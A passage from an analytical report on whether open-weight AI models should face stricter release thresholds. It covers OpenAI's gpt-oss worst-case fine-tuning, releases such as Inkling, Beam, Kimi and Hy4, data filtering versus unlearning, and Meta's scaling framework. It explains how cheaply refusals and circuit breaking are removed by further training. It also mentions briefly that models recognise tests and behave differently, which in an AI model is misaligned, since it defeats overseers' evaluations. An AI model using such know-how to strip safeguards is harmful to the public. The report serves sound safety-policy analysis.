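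The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues compared the most dangerous version of their own model with open models they hadn't fine-tuned. When they tested gpt-oss without extra training or a browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

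#### Cybersecurity

For the hacking version, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also built five simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together.

After the extra training, the model's score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. On the simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints. Supervised training on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps added no more than four points.

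Removing refusals couldn't help here because the original model never refused the cyber tasks. Web access rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks, which may be why more training on hacking didn't fix these weaknesses.

### How the result supported release

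OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions that the company asked before release. One was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even its own training methods had not taken the model that far. The other was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI found that it would not. (Whether a comparable public model is a good enough reason to publish is a separate dispute.)

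In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI began treating its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. It was hosting a model at that level while checking that the model it planned to publish would stay below High even after an attack. For these two models, OpenAI in effect applied a lower capability threshold to open release than to hosted deployment.

The argument depends on o3 being below High, which outsiders can't check. METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method before the release and sent OpenAI 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them.

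The missing criteria matter because o3 was close to the High threshold. It beat the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. If OpenAI had defined High as beating experts on most of the tests, o3 would have qualified, and a fine-tuned model's slightly lower score would have been much weaker evidence that the model was below High.

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the company should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an unpublished draft.

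### What the study could not rule out

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model simple tools, while other researchers have got better results by letting a model divide work among several copies of itself. They also did not try continuing the model's pretraining on material that OpenAI had filtered out, which an attacker could do.

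Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps where a real attack could stall. A model could score poorly on them and still help an attacker in some untested way, or score well and be of little use in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues also didn't fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far from the High threshold in that category.

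They warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because open releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. They expect that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High.

The Centre for Future Generations notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

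### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on July 15, 2026, and those of Inkling-Small two weeks later. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly asked whether publication would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It didn't consider a favourable answer sufficient, so it also asked whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

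The company's own tests covered three areas:

- weapons and cyberattacks, including whether a model could apply what it knew in realistic settings
- a broad set of harmful requests, some of which required the model to use tools
- harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, each paired with a harmless one that looked similar.

Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all three.

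Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, for instance in conversations about suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study of Inkling and Inkling-Small, using versions with their refusals suppressed to estimate the worst each could do in weapons and cyber work without safeguards (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026; *Inkling-Small Model Card*, 2026). The company concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond what was already available.

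The two cards contain no weapons or cyber scores for the altered versions, so readers can't tell how close those versions came to any limit. The cards report how well the ordinary versions resisted harmful requests, but those results depend heavily on the test. On StrongREJECT, Inkling and the eight models in its card's comparison all scored between 98% and 99.8%. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, Claude Fable 5 scored 96%, Inkling 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36%.

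A competitor's later results are consistent with the company's conclusion that Inkling added little to existing models, at least for the ordinary version in biology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 55.5% on a test of practical virology, while GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public when Inkling came out, scored 56.4%. Human experts scored 21.1%, so the company's conclusion doesn't mean Inkling's abilities were modest.

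Thinking Machines doesn't present its method as a complete standard for release. It has yet to decide what evidence should justify each wider stage of access, or how much uncertainty should count against moving to that stage.

### Other releases in 2026

Reflection AI published its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The company compared Beam with 12 other open models in biology and rated the risk "Limited", meaning the release wouldn't materially add to the threat from comparable open models.

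The biology scores are for Beam with its refusals in place. Removing the refusals would probably change some results very little. On a test of advanced biology, Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, and leaving those out raised its accuracy only from 37.9% to 39.8%. But this adjustment can't show what Beam would learn from further training on biology, which was the other part of OpenAI's method.

Reflection also ran a trial in which twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Experts designed the scoring scheme, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for most of the difference.

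Twenty people is a small sample to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. If one person in a group of ten scores above zero, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between less than 1% and about 45%. A would-be attacker could also spend months on the task, rather than the five hours allowed in the test.

Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails but didn't retrain it. Of these 2026 assessments, the one for Inkling is closest to OpenAI's method, though OpenAI published much more detail.

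### Allowing for stronger attackers

A worst-case test shows only the worst that the testers could achieve. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing begins, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. These attributes are technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues specified their attacker's skill, data and budget, but not how long the attacker would keep trying.

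#### More money

METR was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. Even if the start-up meant no harm, an attacker could download the improved model for free.

A developer can estimate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve by testing at several smaller budgets and extending the trend. Suppose a model scores 42 on a dangerous-capability test after $10,000 of fine-tuning, 46 after $100,000 and 50 after $1 million. An attacker with $10 million might then raise the score to 54. This estimate is rough because the trend could flatten or steepen, but a developer who relied on the score of 50 would be assuming that no attacker will spend more than $1 million.

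#### More time

An attacker who fails can try again. Wallace and colleagues estimate the share of challenges that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, and α allows for repeated attempts failing in the same way. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and with *p* at 5% the model would need about 27 attempts to solve 75% of the challenges. If α is 0.5, it would need about 730.

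Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional hacking challenges. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code on its own computers, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

Allowing even a few attempts can raise a model's score substantially. On a test of disguising hazardous DNA orders to get past screening software, Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt. When Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each task, the score was 51.6%. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can recognise a good answer.

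#### Better tools

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. Reflection ran Beam's cyber tests with a harness it had not tuned for hacking, and says a stronger one could raise the scores significantly. After release, attackers can build or download a better harness.

Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a model's training, tools or type of release changes. Once the weights are public, developers can still use new test results to warn defenders and inform the next release.

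### Leaving a safety margin

A safety margin between the test result and the threshold has to cover two different kinds of error: imprecision in the scores and whatever the testers missed.

Random error can make a score too high or too low. If a model answers each of TroubleshootingBench's 52 questions once and gets 40% right, its true score could plausibly be up to 13 points higher or lower. Using four times as many questions would halve this error.

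The other error comes from testers failing to draw out everything a model can do. It mostly makes scores too low, and asking more questions doesn't correct it. A model that fails a dangerous task may still be able to complete it when tested with a different method. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can establish that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Models can add to the problem, because they increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently.

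The right margin depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose publishing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as withholding a harmless one. The developer should then publish only if the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is below 10%. With a hosted model, the developer can correct a mistake, so it might consider the two mistakes equally bad and accept a chance of up to 50%.

The table applies this rule to an invented test on which 60 points is the dangerous level. The standard error measures the typical size of the random error. The last column also subtracts seven points to account for attackers with more money and better tools.

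| Standard error | Highest score for hosting | Highest score for publication | With allowance for stronger attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60 | 56 | 49 |
| 1.5 points | 60 | 58 | 51 |
| Almost 0 | 60 | 60 | 53 |

The developer could not release the weights of a model that scored 50 if the standard error was 3 points, but it could if it asked four times as many questions and got the same score. Extra questions alone could not raise the highest score allowed for release above 53. To release a model that scored higher, the developer would have to justify an allowance smaller than seven points, by attacking the model before release with larger budgets and better tools and showing that those attacks barely raised its score.

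Tse and colleagues expect more uncertainty about residual risk for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody knows how well the remaining safeguards will work after further training. They want developers to report that uncertainty along with the risk estimate and consider it when deciding whether to release a model.

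## Can protections built into the weights raise the threshold?

Trained refusals are a poor reason to publish a more capable model, because anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply. A developer could instead try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Users would have to teach it that knowledge, which takes suitable training data and probably far more money than removing refusals. If restoring the ability costs enough, the published model keeps some of its protection.

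Suppose the hypothetical developer's 100-point scale now measures general ability, and dangerous ability normally rises with it. The developer will host models publicly up to a score of 80 but release weights openly only up to 50, because users strip the refusals out of open models. It then finds a way to keep dangerous material out of the weights, which removes three-quarters of the risk even after users tamper with the model.

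| Version of the model | Share of risk that remains | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Published, unfiltered | 1 | 50 |
| Published, filtered | 1/4 | 70 |
| Hosted, unfiltered | 1/8 | 80 |
| Hosted, filtered | 1/32 | 100 |

If the developer hosts an unfiltered model and publishes a filtered one, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10. If it filters both, each ceiling rises by 20 points and the gap stays at 30. In practice, the gap would probably still shrink a little, because the missing knowledge and the server-side safeguards would stop many of the same novices.

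If the threshold measures dangerous ability directly, filtering the training data lowers the model's score and leaves the threshold unchanged. The developer can then publish a model with stronger general abilities without crossing the threshold.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models learned from all of it, and others from a version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

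Their filter worked in two stages. The first checked each document against a list of keywords that a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of those keywords, about 92% of the text, went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, then screened the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword list had flagged.

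O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless questions on topics close to dangerous ones. A model could score 46% on the original test just by picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

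The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on biology documents of the kind the filter had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it after 10,000 updates to their weights and about 300 million tokens. Protections added after training had failed with less than a tenth of that amount of retraining.

In absolute terms, this is still a small attack. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP documents and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000, compared with Vonk's $1,200 for undoing GLM-5.3's safety training. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

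A cost of that size would stop most amateurs, but not a state or an attacker with $1 million, the case OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss. Only one person has to pay it, since anyone who restores the knowledge can share the resulting weights.

#### What filtering doesn't prevent

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. The team argues that such a model offers limited help, because a person who can find the passage can also read it. That argument is more convincing for a small model than for a leading one, which could explain a difficult paper to a novice, combine it with others, and find mistakes in the novice's plan.

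The experiment also provides little evidence about the largest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than 200 times as many parameters as the models in the study, which were trained only until they could answer half the original WMDP-Bio questions. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary science left in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues call for tests on larger models to find out whether filtering keeps working as capability grows.

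By the time O'Brien and colleagues published their study, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering their training data. According to the study, none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

Filtering also removes knowledge that has legitimate uses, and general tests don't measure this loss. The topics in WMDP-Bio include viral vectors, which medical researchers use to carry genes into cells, so a filtered model would be less useful to them. The host of a filtered model could make up for this by connecting it to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit access in this way, because anyone can connect a downloaded copy to whatever documents they have.

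### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to decide what is dangerous before training the model. If the developer misses something, it may have to repeat an expensive training run. With "unlearning" methods, developers instead try to remove knowledge from a finished model.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these methods. Circuit breaking trains a model on both harmless and harmful text. The training preserves the model's internal activity on harmless text but pushes its activity on harmful text in an unrelated direction, so that the model can no longer process the harmful subject properly.

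Before any tampering with the weights, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model had to rate each answer separately. Both methods had only minor effects on general ability. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also made the model answer poorly even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

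But further training quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the training data was ordinary Wikipedia text rather than text about biology. The same training left the filtered models' scores on risky biology unchanged. An organisation that adapts a model could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, just as it could remove refusals.

Unlearning probably fails this way because it hides knowledge more than it erases it. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can bring them back.

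One way around this is to train a new model to imitate another on filtered material, so that the new model doesn't pick up the dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues did this, and their results agreed with those for filtering, but they used models with at most 500 million parameters and tested them against only 500 steps of further training.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the knowledge with falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the false versions into the last phase of training. This slightly slowed later attempts to teach the models the real facts, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of risky biology. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

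### Training a model to resist modification

A developer can also try to make the protection harder to undo by attacking the model during training and teaching it to withstand the attack. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to try to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model not to produce it. Another method, TAR, simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

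O'Brien and colleagues added latent adversarial training to circuit breaking in their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The combination resisted some hostile prompts better than circuit breaking alone but performed about the same overall, and ordinary further training also undid it. They left TAR out because it is expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

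In the research reviewed, fine-tuning could consistently undo methods such as circuit breaking within several hundred steps, often within a few dozen. These methods are more useful when added to training data filtering. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted hostile prompts and direct interference with their internal activity better than models with either protection alone. No tested combination withstood attacks that both retrained the model and supplied it with the missing information.

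### Why biology may be easier than cybersecurity

Filtering training data seems to work for some dangers but not others. Maini et al. and Li et al. filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and both found that their models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien et al. suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise scientific facts because it learns them from a small number of documents. They suggest that being rude or complying with a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge, and that a model can pick up these tendencies from almost any text.

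Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is of the first sort. Someone who wants to alter a virus needs facts about that virus and about laboratory methods, which appear in a fairly small specialist literature. Thinking Machines is interested in the same dangers and wants to know whether better-chosen training data or later training can reduce abilities that depend on specialised knowledge. In July 2026 it described this as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

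Hacking draws more on general skill. To find a flaw, a model has to read code, understand what the programmer intended and notice where the program does something else. A model needs the same skills to fix bugs, so a developer can't remove all the text that teaches those skills and still produce a good programming model.

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous supports the same conclusion. Extra training on hacking barely improved the model, whose main weaknesses were not specific to hacking. If adding specialist training does little to improve a model's hacking, leaving that training out may not weaken its hacking much either. A model that gets better at long programming tasks will probably get better at hacking too, whatever its developer filtered out of the training data.

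Restoring the skill should also be easier in cybersecurity than in biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a test program worked, so an attacker can give a model a lot of practice without hiring experts. Testing a biological procedure takes a laboratory and often weeks.

The difference is one of degree, because biology also involves reasoning, such as working out why an experiment failed. A multiple-choice test of facts doesn't measure how much of that reasoning ability a filtered model keeps.

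### What Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba did

In autumn 2026, three Chinese companies limited the cyberattack training of their newest models. Moonshot published the most useful figures. It removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, but kept general coding skills. The company planned to publish the weights by November 4, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

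Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that it had trained without these measures. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. The filtered model failed twice as often but still did better than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth of hacking ability from one Kimi model to the next but didn't stop it.

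If harm were proportional to the success rate, this filtering would have removed about a tenth of the harm. That would raise the hypothetical developer's open-release ceiling by less than 2 points, compared with 20 points for a filter that removes three-quarters of the harm. The real effect could be larger, because the unfiltered model scored close to the maximum and a harder test might show a bigger difference between the two versions.

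Tencent tried to keep defensive skills in its Hy4 model while removing offensive ones. The company filtered out training data on writing exploits, taking apart compiled software and testing systems by breaking into them, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on November 4 and promised to publish the weights along with system cards. It released the weights on November 20, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

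Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of hacking, and concluded that it couldn't make harmful biological experiments much easier, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026). These findings don't isolate the effect of filtering, since Hy4 might have been poor at hacking without it. Tencent also kept Hy4's ability to find software flaws so that it could help repair them. Hy4 could therefore still help an attacker find flaws to exploit.

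Alibaba used a similar filter on Qwen4-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model it launched on November 16. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company kept training data on finding and fixing flaws, removed data meant to improve attack skills, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships but not those of Qwen4-Max. The filter therefore adds to the safeguards on a hosted model, and Alibaba hasn't relied on it to justify an open release.

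It is hard to tell whether filtering made Qwen4-Max worse at ordinary programming. The model scored 75.7 on one coding test, just above Claude Opus 5.5's 74.2, but only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5.5 scored 59.6. To find out whether filtering contributed to the low Terminal-Bench score, Alibaba would have to compare Qwen4-Max with an unfiltered version, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro.

### What evidence would justify publishing a more capable model?

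Tse and colleagues want developers to set capability triggers more conservatively for open weights, because no hosted safeguards will reduce the risk after release. A developer that cites filtering to justify a higher open-release threshold should be able to show that the filtering reduces some of the risk that hosted safeguards would have reduced.

The developer would first need a comparison like Moonshot's, between the filtered model and an otherwise similar unfiltered one. Training a second model with trillions of parameters is very expensive, but the developer could train pairs of smaller models at several sizes. If the protection weakened as the models grew, the developer would have reason to expect less protection in the full-sized model.

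The developer would also have to try to restore the ability during its worst-case fine-tuning before release. It can do this unusually well because it has the documents it removed, which are probably the best training material for an attacker. OpenAI didn't try this with gpt-oss. The test should also include web search and other tools, since filtered models can use information they are given.

The most important factor is how the score rises with the money spent on restoring it. The invented figures below are for a developer that considers a score of 60 dangerous in either field.

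| Version tested | Biology score | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 75 | 75 |
| Filtered | 35 | 67 |
| Filtered, then $10,000 of retraining | 38 | 72 |
| Filtered, then $1 million of retraining | 50 | 75 |

In biology, the filter works well enough to support releasing the weights. The unfiltered model would be far above the limit, but an attacker with $1 million could only bring the filtered model to 10 points below it. The developer would have to decide whether that margin is enough to allow for richer attackers and for someone sharing a more capable version.

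The filtered model exceeds the cybersecurity limit even before anyone retrains it. Users download the whole model, so the developer can't release its biology capabilities without its hacking capabilities. Until the developer can lower the cyber score too, it would have to keep this model hosted or publish a weaker one.

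## How do frameworks with a single set of thresholds treat open weights?

A company with a single set of capability thresholds can still treat open-weight models more strictly than hosted ones, because the planned type of release can affect how hard testers push the model and which safeguards count. Meta is the most useful example because it hosts some models and releases the weights of others under the same framework.

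Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, covers five types of deployment. Meta can use a model internally, give it to a few vetted outsiders, try it on a small percentage of its users, release it in its products, or publish the weights. The same three risk levels apply to all five:

- Moderate or lower: the model could not substantially contribute to any catastrophe on Meta's list, in any plausible deployment.
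- High: deploying the model could substantially contribute to one.
- Critical: continued development could substantially contribute to one, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned deployment.

Meta uses "threat scenarios" to describe how each catastrophe might happen. In one, a small group with little skill succeeds at complex biological work. In another, an AI system helps attackers take over a company's network with far less time or money than they would otherwise need.

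Meta assigns a model's risk level before adding safeguards. It may then deploy a High model if it can show that safeguards reduce its risk to Moderate. The table of these rules does not distinguish between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set stricter rules for dangerous models but counted fewer models as dangerous. Its main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Version 2 defines "uniquely enable" as being the essential controlling factor. Under the newer test, a model only needs to be a material factor.

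| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for High or Critical | Uniquely enables a threat scenario | Substantially contributes to one |
| Response to a Critical model | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Response to a High model | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Response to a Moderate model | Release | Deploy |
| Risk areas | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |

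Suppose a model gives a group of novices real help with a biological weapon, but a skilled tutor could have helped them just as much. The model might have passed the 2025 test, because with such a tutor available it isn't the controlling factor. Under the 2026 test, it would probably be rated High and need safeguards. Meta could host it behind filters and monitoring, but to release the weights, Meta would need safeguards that still work in a downloaded copy.

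More models now need safeguards, and hosted models have more safeguards available than open-weight ones, so the revision probably widened the gap between what Meta may host and what it may publish. But the new labels may matter less than the new test. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which announced the first framework, already listed mitigations among the company's ways of keeping risk acceptable. It also described open-sourcing AI as "not optional" for American leadership in technology.

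### One threshold, different tests

Meta records the planned release when it starts work on a model, and the plan affects the tests that follow.

| | Hosted, prompts only | Hosted, with fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta tests for cyber ability | The model with tools and supporting software | The same, plus fine-tuned versions | The same, plus fine-tuned versions |
| Attackers Meta considers | People who use jailbreaks through an API | Also people who train the model further | Also people who train the model further |
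| Safeguards available | Refusals, filters, rate limits, monitoring, identity checks | The same, but customers may weaken the refusals | Only protections in the weights |

Hosted fine-tuning and open weights get the same tests, which fits the earlier argument that a hosted model should face a lower threshold if customers can retrain it.

Meta's cyber tests show how a single threshold can work as two. Meta first gives the model ten attempts at each of several simple capture-the-flag challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it Moderate or lower and doesn't require harder tests. If the model solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High for that type of deployment and delays the deployment until the harder tests are complete.

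Suppose a model has a 12% chance of solving any challenge in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, it solves 72% of the challenges within ten attempts. This is below the 75% threshold, so Meta can host the model without further cyber testing. Before an open release, Meta must also fine-tune the model to try to make it more dangerous. If this raises the chance per attempt to 14%, the model solves 78% of the challenges within ten attempts. This is above the same threshold, so Meta has to run the harder tests before it can publish the weights.

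This difference may be small for hacking, since further training barely improved gpt-oss's scores. It may be larger in biology if the developer has filtered the training data.

The harder tests are closer to real attacks. A model can be rated High by breaking through a simulated corporate network from start to finish, without setting off standard defences, in at least one of ten attempts. It can also be rated High by producing a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

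### When the release plan changes the risk level

The release plan can also determine whether a model is rated High or Critical. A model is Critical if it could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk "in the proposed deployment context".

Suppose a model would be the controlling factor in a biological attack, but filters on Meta's servers would reliably prevent that use. The model counts as High if Meta plans to host it, because the filters can mitigate the risk, but as Critical if Meta plans to publish it and no built-in safeguard works.

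A Critical rating also restricts development, because Meta must limit access to the weights so tightly that ordinary work on the model becomes impractical. Read literally, the framework would make Meta restrict research on a model because it had planned to publish it. Meta would presumably avoid this by deciding to host the model instead.

The wording also conflicts with Meta's description of the levels as risk before mitigation, because Meta has to judge whether its safeguards would be enough before it can decide whether a model is Critical on this ground.

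### Could a published model have adequate safeguards?

Version 2 of Meta's framework does not expressly forbid Meta from publishing the weights of a High model. It counts open release as deployment, and it permits deployment once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If only hosted safeguards can reduce it that far, the framework implicitly rules out publication. Whether it does depends on which of Meta's requirements is decisive.

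| Requirement for a High model | Could a published model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate against realistic attackers | Only if they survive further training |
| The model refuses or answers safely often enough on a biology test | Yes, if Meta tests only the version it publishes |
| Meta protects the weights from tampering and theft | Not once they are public |

#### Realistic attackers

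The first requirement is the most demanding. For open-weight releases, Meta says it would consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through continued training. Such training can remove trained refusals, so refusals can't bring a High model down to Moderate. Filtering the training data might, at least in biology, if restoring the missing knowledge takes enough resources. The framework therefore leaves a way to publish such a model, but only by using methods that nobody has yet shown to work on the largest models.

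Meta may also consider what an attack would cost and whether attackers could get the computing power, materials or laboratory they need. This could justify publishing a model that only someone with a very large budget could use to cause harm.

#### Refusal scores

The second requirement is much easier for a published model to meet. Meta gives the example of BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses to provide information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. Meta may raise these figures when a model's abilities or its deployment create more risk.

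A score of 40% under attack means 60% of dangerous requests get an unsafe answer. If two attacks succeeded independently at that rate, someone who tried both would get an unsafe answer 84% of the time. On a hosted model, Meta's monitoring might catch that person.

A published model could score well above both BioTIER figures at release and refuse almost nothing after a user retrains it. Refusal scores therefore bar the open release of a High model only if Meta also applies them to retrained versions. The passage on attackers who train the model further suggests that Meta should do so, but Meta presents the BioTIER figures only as an illustration and doesn't connect them to that passage.

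#### Securing the weights

The third requirement looks like an outright ban on publishing the weights of a High model. Meta promises stronger access controls on those weights and protection against tampering and theft, and publishing them would defeat both.

But Meta requires this security before it considers a model for deployment, so the duty may last only until release. This reading is more plausible because if the duty continued after release, no open release of a High model could comply, and Meta would have little reason to include open release among the deployments it permits with safeguards.

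Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final decision. Either can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the deployment. The framework gives no outside body a veto, so Meta decides which models to publish based on its own reading of these requirements.

### Loss of control

Meta treats the way a model is released as less important for loss of control than for cyberattacks and weapons. It expects catastrophes in those two areas to come mainly from people misusing hosted or open models, but thinks loss of control could be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including internal use. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their open-weight framework.

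This is reasonable for some of the dangers Meta lists, such as AI development moving too fast for the company to test its models. It is less convincing for the danger that people lose the ability to monitor what an AI system does while it operates. Meta's planned safeguards include ways to keep models easy to monitor and systems that detect suspicious behaviour, but Meta can't run those systems on other people's copies after an open release.

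Meta's reports are supposed to cover risks the company has seen in earlier deployments, including trials with a small share of users. By hosting a model first, Meta could also discover that the model behaves differently in use than in tests, and decide not to publish the weights.

### Other developers' frameworks

Like Meta's framework, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, has one set of levels and adjusts the tests. OpenAI expects its testers to account for the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning a model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before deployment. OpenAI didn't have to decide whether any safeguard could still work after gpt-oss's weights were published, because it concluded that the model stayed below High even after fine-tuning.

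Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for stronger security for the weights of models with critical capabilities, because people who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards. The same reasoning counts against publishing those weights. Google hosts its strongest models, the Gemini series, and publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

Amazon's 2025 framework commits the company not to deploy models above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. This commitment would bar open release only if Amazon decided that built-in protections were not appropriate safeguards.

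In August 2025, xAI set a target for its deployed systems to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Filters can help a hosted model meet this target, but an open-weight model would have to meet it through its own refusals and could stop meeting it after a user retrained it. As with Meta's BioTIER figures, the result depends on whether the company tests the model before or after someone has tampered with it.

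Outside reviewers have paid less attention to open-weight release than to other parts of the frameworks. METR's comparison of twelve policies covers the security of weights and the conditions for halting deployment, but open-weight release is not one of its points of comparison.

### How Meta hosted Muse Spark

Meta's Muse models provide a practical test of its framework. Meta presented version 2 of the framework and its safety report on Muse Spark, the first Muse model, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 8, 2026).

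According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the model was likely High for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. Meta added several layers of protection and judged the remaining risk acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, its assistant.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* says the model might have been High risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards. With safeguards, it rates the risk as Moderate or lower for a chat interface within Meta AI. That rating wouldn't apply to a downloadable copy, which someone could run without the interface or its protections.

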